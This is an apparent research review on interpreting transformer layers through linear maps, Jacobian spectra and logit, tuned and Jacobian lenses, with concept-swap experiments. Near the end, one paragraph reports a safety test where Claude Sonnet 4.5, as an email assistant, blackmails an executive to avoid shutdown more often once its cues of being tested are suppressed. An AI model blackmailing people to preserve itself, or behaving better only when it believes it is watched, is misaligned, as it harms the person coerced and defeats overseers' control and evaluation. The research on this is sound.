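### Does the linear map beat deletion on new text?

Erdogan and colleagues also measured perplexity after changing eight attention layers, with maps fitted to either C4 or Wikipedia text. Deletion has two perplexity values where the result depended on which text DROP used to choose the layers.

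| Model | Test text | Deleted | Map fitted to the same source | Map fitted to the other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C4 | 11.35–11.40 | 11.37 | 12.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wikipedia | 7.39–7.48 | 7.18 | 9.57 |
| Mistral-7B | C4 | 9.20 | 9.08 | 9.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Wikipedia | 6.81 | 5.59 | 7.33 |

Replacing the layer with the linear map works better than deleting it in three of the four cases where the fitting and test text come from the same source, and about as well in the fourth. When the sources differ, it works worse than deletion every time. At least for these layers, much of the map's benefit seems specific to the kind of text used to fit it. A researcher who wants to interpret the matrix as a description of the layer should therefore repeat the replacement test on text from another source.

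Deletion, used as a control, may exaggerate the importance of what a layer computes. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared plain deletion with a linear correction. Perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.11 to 2,217 with plain deletion, but only to about 20 with a least-squares map. Average accuracy on six benchmarks differed much less, falling from 70% to 58% with deletion and to 63% with the map. Much of the rise in perplexity after deletion may therefore come from a mismatch between the remaining layers, such as states with the wrong scale, which a linear map can correct without reproducing what the missing layers computed. The result also depended on the text used to fit the map. Examples of instructions and answers gave the 63% accuracy, while ordinary web text gave 56%, slightly below plain deletion.

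## What do the eigenvalues and singular values of a layer's linear map show?

A layer's linear map is a matrix, and one with 4,096 rows and columns has nearly 17 million entries, too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore summarise it by its singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches, shrinks and turns vectors, something replacement tests don't show. Most of this work uses Jacobians, so it describes how a layer responds to small changes in its input.

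### Stretching, turning and temporary growth

The singular value decomposition of a layer's matrix J is USVᵀ. Each column of V is an input direction, the matching column of U is the direction J maps it to, and the matching singular value is the factor by which its length changes.

An eigenvector is a direction that J maps onto itself, multiplied by a number called the eigenvalue. If J turns every vector in some plane, no direction in that plane maps onto itself, and the eigenvalues become a pair of complex numbers, a ± bi. The size of the pair, √(a² + b²), gives the growth per step, and its angle in the complex plane gives the amount of turning. Three small matrices show how these measures differ:

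| Matrix, row by row | Eigenvalues | Singular values | Henrici departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0), (0, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5), (0.5, 1) | 1 ± 0.5i | 1.12 and 1.12 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2), (0, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.12 and 0.12 | 0.94 |

The matrix in the top row stretches vectors in one direction and shrinks them in the other. The middle matrix turns every vector by about 27 degrees and lengthens it by 12%. A matrix that lengthens every vector by 12% without turning it would have the same singular values, but comparing U with V would reveal the turn.

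The matrix in the bottom row has eigenvalues of 0.5, which suggests that it halves everything. But it maps (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which is twice as long. If we keep applying it, the length goes from 1 to 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00 and 0.63. The vector shrinks in the end, as the eigenvalues predict, but they don't reveal the temporary growth. This can happen only if the matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other or that it has too few of them. For a normal matrix, the singular values are simply the sizes of the eigenvalues. The Henrici departure measures how far a matrix is from this:

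δ(J) = √(1 − Σ|λᵢ|² / Σσᵢ²)

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues and σᵢ the singular values. The departure is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 for a strongly non-normal one.

Eigenvalues are most useful when the same matrix is applied many times. Each layer of a network has its own matrix and applies it once, so a vector's temporary growth matters more than its eventual decline. The eigenvalues of the individual layers also don't determine those of the whole stack.

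### Residual vision networks

In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019), Rothauge, Hu and colleagues computed Jacobians, with the skip connection included, for ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, which classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In most residual units, a large share of the singular values were equal to 1, and the distribution barely changed between images.

A singular value of 1 mostly reflects the architecture, because the skip connection copies a unit's input in any direction that the unit's own weights ignore. When Rothauge and colleagues multiplied the skip connection by a constant, the large group of equal singular values moved to that constant. The units that reduce the image's resolution at the start of the network's second and third stages did not have this group.

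They also compared adversarial changes, which are small changes to an image designed to make the classifier fail, with random noise of the same size. In the third stage, the effect of random noise shrank, while the effect of the adversarial changes jumped near the end. This jump occurred even though fewer singular values exceeded 1 at that point than earlier, because the adversarial changes had lined up with the input direction that the last unit stretched most. The number of stretching directions is therefore a poor measure of safety if an attacker can aim at the strongest one.

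Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, removed the skip connection's contribution and studied the Jacobian of each block's own update. They trained networks with fully connected or convolutional layers on five image datasets, and found four regularities:

- The states for one image lie at equal distances along a line.
- The strongest input and output directions match each other, and they are shared across blocks.
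- In fully connected networks, the Jacobian of each update has a rank no higher than the number of classes.
- The largest singular value of an update is inversely proportional to depth.

The equal distances follow from the other properties. Suppose all blocks stretch the same direction, and block i has a singular value of 1/i. If the state starts with length c in that direction, block 1 adds c, making it 2c. Block 2 adds half of 2c, and block 3 adds a third of 3c, so every block adds c. Li and Papyan prove this for two classes, assuming the linear approximations are exact.

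The alignment was absent before training and in trained eight-block networks without skip connections. Randomly skipping blocks during training strengthened it, as did heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights. One explanation, from their theoretical model, is that if every block is penalized for the squared size of its Jacobian, many small pushes in the same direction incur a smaller total penalty than one large push.

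These results hold for Jacobians at training images. At the boundary between classes, the states grew exponentially instead of in equal steps. Alignment doesn't seem to require good generalisation. Li and Papyan say it occurs in models that generalise well, but their fully connected network reached only 58.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Fernando and Guitchounts on three language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed full Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They computed them at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and included the skip connection. For OLMo, they repeated the analysis on an intermediate checkpoint and on the untrained, randomly initialized model.

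They call these Jacobians exact, but they took each token's state from a normal run of the model and then passed it through the layer without the other tokens, so attention put all its weight on the token itself. The Jacobians are therefore exact for a layer that processes one token, but could differ considerably from those of the same layer in the middle of a passage. They also computed the eigenvalues from the mean of the 1,000 Jacobians, and we have seen that a mean Jacobian need not resemble the individual ones.

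Fernando and Guitchounts divide Llama's 32 layers into three groups. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is around a million in layers 0 to 4. It falls to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, where only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues have a magnitude above 1, and rises to between 100,000 and a million in layers 20 to 31. OLMo and Gemma have similar patterns. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute these groups largely to architecture, but in the untrained OLMo the eigenvalues cluster around 1 in every layer after the first, and the full three-part pattern of eigenvalues appears only in trained models.

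Their other main measure is self-alignment, which compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions to which it sends them:

self-alignment = ‖VᵀU‖² / 64

Here V and U contain only those 64 directions, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both sets span the same subspace and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in Llama and OLMo. Averages by depth were:

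| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In Llama, the Henrici departure falls from 0.91 to 0.47 as self-alignment rises. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a shift from rotation to symmetry and call the early layers near-pure rotators. That name is misleading because a pure rotation has a condition number of 1 and a Henrici departure of 0, while Llama's early layers have a condition number near a million and a Henrici departure near 0.9. They resemble the bottom matrix in the earlier table, which strongly stretches one direction and maps it to a different one.

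### Do late layers become symmetric?

The skip connection adds the identity matrix to every Jacobian. The identity is symmetric, so a layer's Jacobian can look more symmetric simply because the layer's own update has become smaller.

For the matrix with rows (1, t) and (0, 1), where t is the layer's own contribution, the Henrici departure is 0.94 when t = 4 and 0.33 when t = 0.5. The layer's update has the same form in both cases and is as non-normal as a matrix can be.

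Fernando and Guitchounts tested this explanation by removing the identity from their Jacobians. In Llama, the self-alignment of the remainder stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The symmetry mostly disappears with the identity, so the skip connection seems to cause its rise, although they conclude that this result rules the skip connection out. They also report that the size of the update's Jacobian, relative to that of the whole layer, falls from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth, and that the symmetry changes with this ratio as the identity comes to dominate. Late layers are therefore closer to copying their input, but the update they add to it remains non-normal.

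The untrained OLMo supports this reading. Its middle and late layers are almost perfectly symmetric, probably because random weights produce updates that are small compared with the identity. Training then makes the early and middle layers less symmetric, and the late layers are also most symmetric before training. The rise in symmetry with depth is partly architectural, since the untrained model's average already goes from 0.64 in the early layers to 0.98 in the late ones. This difference is largely due to the first layer, which scores only 0.016.

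### Are 98% complex eigenvalues surprising?

Fernando and Guitchounts stress that about 98% of the eigenvalues form complex pairs in every model and at every layer. They infer that trained transformers pass information through rotating modes at every depth, which earlier studies based on singular values had missed.

But nearly all eigenvalues of a large random matrix are complex too. If the entries of a real n × n matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected number of real eigenvalues is about √(2n/π), a standard result in random matrix theory. For n = 4,096 this is about 51, which leaves 98.8% complex. For Gemma's 2,560 dimensions it is about 40, which leaves 98.4%. The skip connection doesn't change these counts, because adding the identity adds 1 to every eigenvalue and leaves its imaginary part unchanged.

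The observed share is about what chance predicts, or slightly lower. It also can't be used to tell early layers from late ones. Fernando and Guitchounts counted any eigenvalue with an imaginary part above one millionth, so 1 ± 0.01i counts as a rotation even though it turns vectors by only 0.6 degrees. The size of the angles would be more informative. The eigenvalues lie close to 1 in untrained OLMo and spread out across the complex plane in the trained model. Training therefore seems to increase the amount of turning.

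The self-alignment scores have better baselines, both the value for random directions and the value for the untrained model. In another part of the study, Fernando and Guitchounts grouped the coordinates of the residual stream by the correlations between their activations, and found that these groups captured more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same size. The effect was strongest in the untrained OLMo. Without that comparison, it could have been mistaken for a learned organisation.

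A related result did hold up in the comparison. Coordinates connected to several groups had unusually strong effects on a layer's output in 24 of OLMo's 32 layers after training, 14 at the intermediate checkpoint and none before training. In Gemma, however, 13 of 42 layers showed the reverse and only four showed the same effect. The share of Llama's layers with a significant effect also depended on the grouping method, ranging from 3% to 50% across the four methods tested.

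### Do different layers use the same directions?

Li and Papyan had asked whether their findings would extend to transformers. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, tested this in more than 30 language models, again with the skip connection removed. To compare two layers, they take the strongest input and output directions of one, V′ and U′, and use them to rewrite the Jacobian J of the other:

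A = U′ᵀ J V′

If both layers send the same inputs to the same outputs, A is nearly diagonal, with J's largest singular values on its diagonal. To get the coupling score, the size of the difference between A and the diagonal matrix of those values is divided by the sum of the singular values, and the result is subtracted from 1.

Trained models showed clear coupling between layers and between tokens, while untrained models showed none. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Across models, average coupling predicted benchmark scores with an R² of 0.8. Aubry and colleagues report that parameter count, depth and width were each less strongly related to the scores.

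They did not report the same comparison for the amount of training data. Coupling grows during training and models trained for longer usually score better, so training length could explain much of the correlation. Another experiment, with three small vision transformers, gave an R² of 0.93 between coupling and test accuracy, but the data points came from successive checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that improve during training would correlate across checkpoints.

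Aubry and colleagues also found that the states of most models grow roughly exponentially with depth, and suggest coupling as the cause. Their argument works only if a layer's strongest output directions match its strongest input directions, so that each layer stretches what the previous one has already stretched. Thirty layers that each add 20% in the same direction multiply the length by 1.2³⁰, or about 237. If the output direction is instead at right angles to the input direction, each layer acts on the same input, and thirty layers add only 30 × 0.2 = 6 times the input's length.

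Fernando and Guitchounts' results count against this assumption. In Llama, the updates had low self-alignment, and a layer's strongest output directions overlapped with the input directions the next layer was most sensitive to no more than random directions would. In trained OLMo, the overlap between successive updates averaged 3.8 times the random value but never exceeded 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies can both be right if the layers share one set of input directions and a different set of output directions, but the exponential growth would then need another explanation. The two studies' Jacobians also differ, since Aubry and colleagues computed theirs with the rest of the prompt present.

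### How many directions pass through the whole stack?

By the chain rule, multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of a small change at one layer on the final state. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise this product by its effective rank, which they define through entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. Whipp uses "effective rank" for a different measure, the number of directions needed to keep 90% of a fit's R².

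In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers together, it was 5.9. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions make it through all the layers, and that this limits how many independent features can get from input to output in a single run of the model.

Neither conclusion follows, because a low effective rank shows only that a few directions dominate the response, and the others may still matter. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and nine of 1. It passes nine directions at full strength and amplifies the tenth, yet its effective rank is only 1.6. The matrices also describe small changes around typical states, whereas replacing one word with another is a large change. Different inputs may also be sensitive to different directions. Fernando and Guitchounts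 apparently multiplied the mean Jacobians of the layers, which makes such differences harder to see.

The figure of 436 is probably too low as well, because they kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama, so no effective rank could exceed 512. The same limit complicates the comparison with the untrained OLMo. The effective rank of OLMo's full stack fell by a factor of eight with training, from about 326 to 42. They describe this as two orders of magnitude, which is true only in comparison with the untrained model's last layer, where a full decomposition gave about 4,006. Training clearly concentrates the response, but we don't know by how much, because the untrained stack's effective rank might have been far above 326 without the limit.

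### What happens when the non-normality is removed?

To find the cause of the low effective rank, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition, which writes each layer's mean Jacobian as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Q changes the coordinates without changing lengths, and Q* reverses that change. Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has entries only above the diagonal. A normal matrix has N = 0. The bottom matrix in the first table is already in this form, with its two 0.5 entries in Λ and its 2 in N.

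They multiplied N by a constant c in every layer, which leaves each layer's eigenvalues unchanged, and recomputed the effective rank of the stack. The last two columns show controls at c = 1. One replaces N with random numbers of the same total size, and the other gives every layer a random Q.

| Model | c = 0 | c = 1 (trained) | c = 2 | Random N | Random Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 | 16.5 |
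| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349 | 305 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – | – |

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models, while changing c barely affected the untrained OLMo. Applying the procedure only to the updates, without the identity, gave similar results. The layers' eigenvalues alone therefore can't explain the concentration.

It's less clear that non-normality is the right explanation. Setting N to zero also changes the singular values, which become the absolute values of the eigenvalues. In the 2 × 2 example they go from 2.12 and 0.12 to 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank rises from 1.02 to 2. Setting N to zero never makes the stretching less even. The test therefore removes uneven stretching together with the mismatch between input and output directions. Random matrices are strongly non-normal too, yet putting them in place of N raised the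 effective rank.

The random-Q control is more informative because it preserves every layer's eigenvalues and singular values and changes only how the directions of one layer relate to those of the others. Llama's effective rank was still only 16.5 under this control, so most of its concentration comes from uneven stretching within individual layers. OLMo's effective rank rose to 305, so the relationship between layers is essential to its concentration. This fits the earlier finding that successive updates overlapped more than chance in OLMo and hardly at all in Llama.

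All of these tests changed the matrices, not the model itself. They show what produces the low effective rank of a linear approximation, but we don't know how removing the non-normal part from the model's layers would change its predictions.

### Maps fitted to many inputs

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) applied spectral analysis to least-squares maps instead of Jacobians. They used 2,000 Wikipedia sequences to fit one matrix to each step between layers in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and RoBERTa. The first three predict the next token, while RoBERTa is an encoder, which has access to the whole text at once.

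Fu and colleagues define effective rank as the number of singular values above a set fraction of the largest. In GPT-2 it fell from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then rose steadily to 756 at layer 11, which they interpret as compression followed by expansion. The pattern doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, since the exponential of the singular values' entropy, which uses no threshold, also falls from 665 to 321 and then rises to 713. However, Delisle and Tan found that one direction comes to dominate GPT-2's residual stream at about the depth where the rank falls, so a few extreme tokens may have influenced the fit. Repeating the analysis without the first token of each sequence, and separately on an untrained model, would help to show whether the pattern reflects compression and expansion.

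RoBERTa's effective rank stayed high throughout, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the difference between encoders and models that predict the next token, though one encoder is too few to establish this. They also write that the middle layers are the most nonlinear, but in their GPT-2 results the fit error is largest at the end, where the error vector is 38% as long as the output vector. Fernando and Guitchounts take this to mean that the map explains about 62% of the output. However, R² is based on squared error, and by that measure the map misses only 0.38², or about 15%.

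In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) fitted a single matrix A to all the steps between layers of DINOv2-Giant, a vision transformer. They used dynamic mode decomposition, a method from the study of physical systems that change over time. The method treats layers as moments in time and chooses A so that the state at layer ℓ + 1 is approximately A times the state at layer ℓ. They averaged the states within each type of token, scaled every average to length 1, and limited A to rank 10.

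The eigenvalues were just below 1 in size and close to the positive real axis, which suggests slow contraction with little turning. But scaling every state to length 1 rules out sustained growth, and a network whose states change only slightly from layer to layer would have eigenvalues near 1 anyway. More interestingly, the eigenvalues were closest to 1 for the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, and contraction was stronger for the tokens that represent patches of it. Jacobs and colleagues also tested stability directly by adding small random changes to the states of the running model. On average, the altered state's direction moved back towards its original path, which is better evidence of contraction than the eigenvalues.

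Near the end of the network, the effective rank of the layer updates fell to about six. Fernando and Guitchounts cite this result and Fu and colleagues' maps as evidence of the same progressive narrowing that they found, but the agreement is weaker than that suggests. Fu and colleagues' maps do not narrow steadily with depth, because GPT-2's last fitted map uses more directions than any earlier one. Jacobs and colleagues measured the variety of the updates, which can be low because the inputs have become similar, even if the layer would respond to inputs in many other directions.

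## Can one linear map stand in for many layers?

A linear map can replace a single layer or all the layers between a middle layer and the output. Researchers mostly use multi-layer maps to interpret a model's computation before it finishes, with a kind of method called a lens. They take the residual stream at a middle layer, apply a map that approximates the remaining layers, and pass the result through the model's output layer to get a ranked list of tokens. The main lenses differ only in the map, but the one that best predicts the model's final answer seems to be a poor guide to the steps that lead to it.

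### Assuming that the remaining layers do nothing

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist passed GPT-2's intermediate states straight through its output layer. The final state is

h_final = h_ℓ + (the sum of all later updates)

and this method, the logit lens, sets the sum to zero:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction from layer to layer.

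Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works badly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the token the model has just read rather than a plausible next one. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gives each token over a large sample of text, then did the same for the model's own predictions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the predictions of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

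"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" gives two reasons why the logit lens can fail. The updates from later layers don't average out to zero, so the output layer may depend on a constant that the lens leaves out. Layers also use different coordinates, so a direction that represents a concept at layer 5 may represent something else at layer 30. An offset can correct the first problem, and a matrix can correct the second.

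### Least-squares jumps between distant layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, found the matrix by least squares. For every pair of layers ℓ < ℓ′ in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, they chose A to minimise

sum of ‖A h_ℓ − h_ℓ′‖²

over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, taking one random position from each. They used no offset and scored the maps on 3,000 other sentences. GPT-2's vectors have 1,600 coordinates here, which leaves fewer than six examples per coefficient, so noise in the coefficients probably lowered the scores somewhat.

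The baseline used the earlier layer's state, unchanged, as the prediction for the later layer, which is what the logit lens assumes. In both models, the fitted maps had a higher R² than this baseline throughout the network. In BERT, the unchanged state was useless as a prediction between most layers. Yom Din and colleagues averaged R² over coordinates with equal weight, so a few coordinates with very large variance can't account for this result.

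The maps also predicted the model's output better than the unchanged state did. From GPT-2's early layers, the mapped state's top token matched the model's final top token 28% to 45% of the time and was among the model's ten most likely tokens 62% to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44, the rate of exact matches was more than 20 percentage points higher with the fitted map than with the unchanged state. In a manual check of 50 sentences with BERT, 85.4% of the top five tokens fit the context grammatically, compared with 52.8% for the unchanged state.

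The evidence doesn't fully support Yom Din and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-2 and BERT often predict the final output in early layers. Before the first layer, GPT-2's state contains only the current token and its position, but a regression can still learn that "States" often follows "United". Some of the early successes may therefore reflect word statistics the map learned from its 9,000 sentences. Part of the map's gain over the unchanged state may also come just from correcting for the average change between layers.

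Shopkhoev and colleagues later used similar maps to remove layers for good, at a noticeable cost in accuracy, as we saw.

### Training the map on the final prediction

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds an offset and changes the training target:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The tuned lens fits a matrix A_ℓ and a bias b_ℓ for each layer ℓ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. This loss penalises only errors that change the predicted probabilities, whereas least squares penalises every error in the predicted state, including errors in directions that hardly affect the output.

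This target has no closed-form solution, so Belrose and colleagues trained each matrix by gradient descent, starting from the identity and running 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens and far less systematic bias toward certain tokens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat. On general text, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations the difference was not significant.

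"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. Removing the directions that most influence the lens from the model's own states tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. The tuned lens is therefore unlikely to depend only on irrelevant correlations, although it may still use some.

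The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open language models can be used to explain closed ones, repeated a logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses and found no sign of a significant change in its results. That check used one random seed and 100 test prompts.

### How a lens can give the answer too early

A map trained to predict the final output can be accurate by using correlations in the data that the later layers don't use. Suppose a model answers questions about the colour of a planet, either Mars (red) or Neptune (blue). At an early layer, the last token's state doesn't yet contain the planet's name, which attention copies from another token later. It does contain a number c for the style of the text, +1 for a children's book and −1 for a scientific article. Half the texts are of each kind, and the question is about Mars in 90% of the children's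 books and about Neptune in 90% of the articles. A map could therefore use c to predict the right colour 90% of the time, even though the later layers don't use c to compute the colour.

Let y be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The least-squares slope of y on c is the average of cy, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The sign of 0.8c gives the right colour in 90% of cases, although the model has not yet looked up the planet. A lens trained on the final prediction would assign 90% probability to red for every children's book. Both lenses are well fitted, so more data wouldn't improve them.

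Changing the style number c does not change the model's answer y, so the derivative of y with respect to c is zero, and a lens built from derivatives would show no colour at this layer. The difference between this lens and a correlational one also matters for a scientific article about Mars, where the correlational lens shows blue but the model later answers red.

Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's own predictions doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. This protects against a lens that solves a task the model can't do, but the lens may still predict an answer from an early layer before the model has computed it.

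### Averaging the effect of small changes

The Jacobian lens uses derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, take the averaged Jacobian J_ℓ from layer ℓ to the end of the network and apply

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average includes effects on later positions, so the top tokens are those that the state makes the model more likely to produce now or later, on average across contexts. If J_ℓ is the identity, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most of their experiments, and for that model they stop one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

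The product J_ℓh_ℓ, like any Jacobian multiplied by its input, isn't a prediction of the output, even though the lens is described as replacing all the later layers with J_ℓ. If the later layers only added 5 to a number, their derivative would be 1, and the lens would return the original number without the 5.

The link to token probabilities is also approximate. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the lens to analyse AI agents, points out that the derivative of the final normalisation depends on the context. Averaging the Jacobians of the residual stream therefore differs from averaging the derivatives of the logits.

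| Method | Map from layer ℓ | What the map captures |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | Nothing about the later layers |
| Yom Din and colleagues | Least-squares matrix | Correlation with a later state |
| Tuned lens | Trained matrix and offset | Correlation with the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | Mean of many Jacobians | Average effect of small changes |

### Which lens finds the intermediate steps?

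Gurnee and colleagues compared three of these methods, leaving out the least-squares map, on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known concept found in neither the question nor the answer. For example, one prompt requires it to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

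They counted a concept as found if it appeared among a lens's top tokens at any layer, and combined the results for top-token lists of different lengths into one score. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, but substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhyming and spelling errors. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the association and rhyming sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

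The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth. The Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength because they want the lens to show the computation rather than predict its result. It is a weakness for anyone who wants to stop a model early and use its provisional answer.

The tuned lens had another weakness in the first third of the network. Its matrix there was nearly the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset. The lens still passed the input on but had learned hardly any correction that varies with the input, so Gurnee and colleagues overstate the problem when they say it ignores the input. Slow training may be part of the reason. If this lens also started at the identity, gradient descent on activations with very uneven variance could have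 left it close to its starting point.

Another of their experiments suggests that correlation itself causes a lens to jump ahead, whatever the training target. To cover words that span several tokens, they built a "template lens" from the average state just before the model produces a given word:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is that average, μ is the average for all the other words, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. The formula has the form of a ridge regression and uses no gradient descent or KL target. It revealed multi-token concepts such as "photosynthesis", for which the Jacobian lens shows only the fragment "phot". But it sometimes showed the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate steps.

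### How much of the state does the Jacobian lens pick out?

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, given by the rows of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than coordinates, so some combination of these directions can usually reproduce any state exactly. To measure how much of a state the directions explain, Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, with nonnegative coefficients. They keep adding directions until the next one improves the reconstruction less than it would if the directions were random.

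In the middle layers, this gives a median of about 25 directions. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what a random set of the same size explains, so the lens misses most of the state. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split activations into many rarely active features. The features it found that the lens missed were mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping.

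Part of a vector can hold little of its variance and still have a large effect on a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept from prompts about it, then split the vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and tried to change its answer by swapping one part of the item's vector for the same part of another item's. Swapping the lens part brought the new item into the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

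However, they first rescaled both parts to the same length. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling increased its relative strength almost fourfold. The experiment shows that a push of a given size works much better along the lens directions, but not that these directions have twelve times the influence when the model runs normally.

### Swapping one concept for another

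A lens may display a word that the model isn't using, so the readout needs testing by intervention. Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the running model. They put the lens directions of the two words side by side in a matrix V, compute the state's coordinates along them as c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and exchange the two numbers:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

If the "spider" and "ant" directions were perpendicular and of length 1, the swap would turn a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" into one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside these two directions stays the same. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap, its top prediction was 6.

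On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap made the answer implied by the new concept rank first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded much less often in all three models.

The "spider" direction may contain some of "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of answers. This supports the view that the model uses the concept before computing the answer, and it is evidence against treating an early "red" in the tuned lens as a finished result.

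They also obtained directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into the part the lens could represent and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the lens directions at later layers.

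The success rate of swaps depends heavily on the type of concept. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps of countries almost always worked, while swaps of numbers never worked at normal strength. Most failures involved concepts that already had little presence in the lens. The model may represent small numbers along different directions from those of the number tokens, or it may handle them in a way the lens doesn't capture.

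In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the hidden ones.

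The researchers used the same kind of removal in a safety test where Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake" and "fictional", the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They had picked the tokens from readouts on the same six prompts, so new scenarios would be a stronger test.

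### Limits and outside checks

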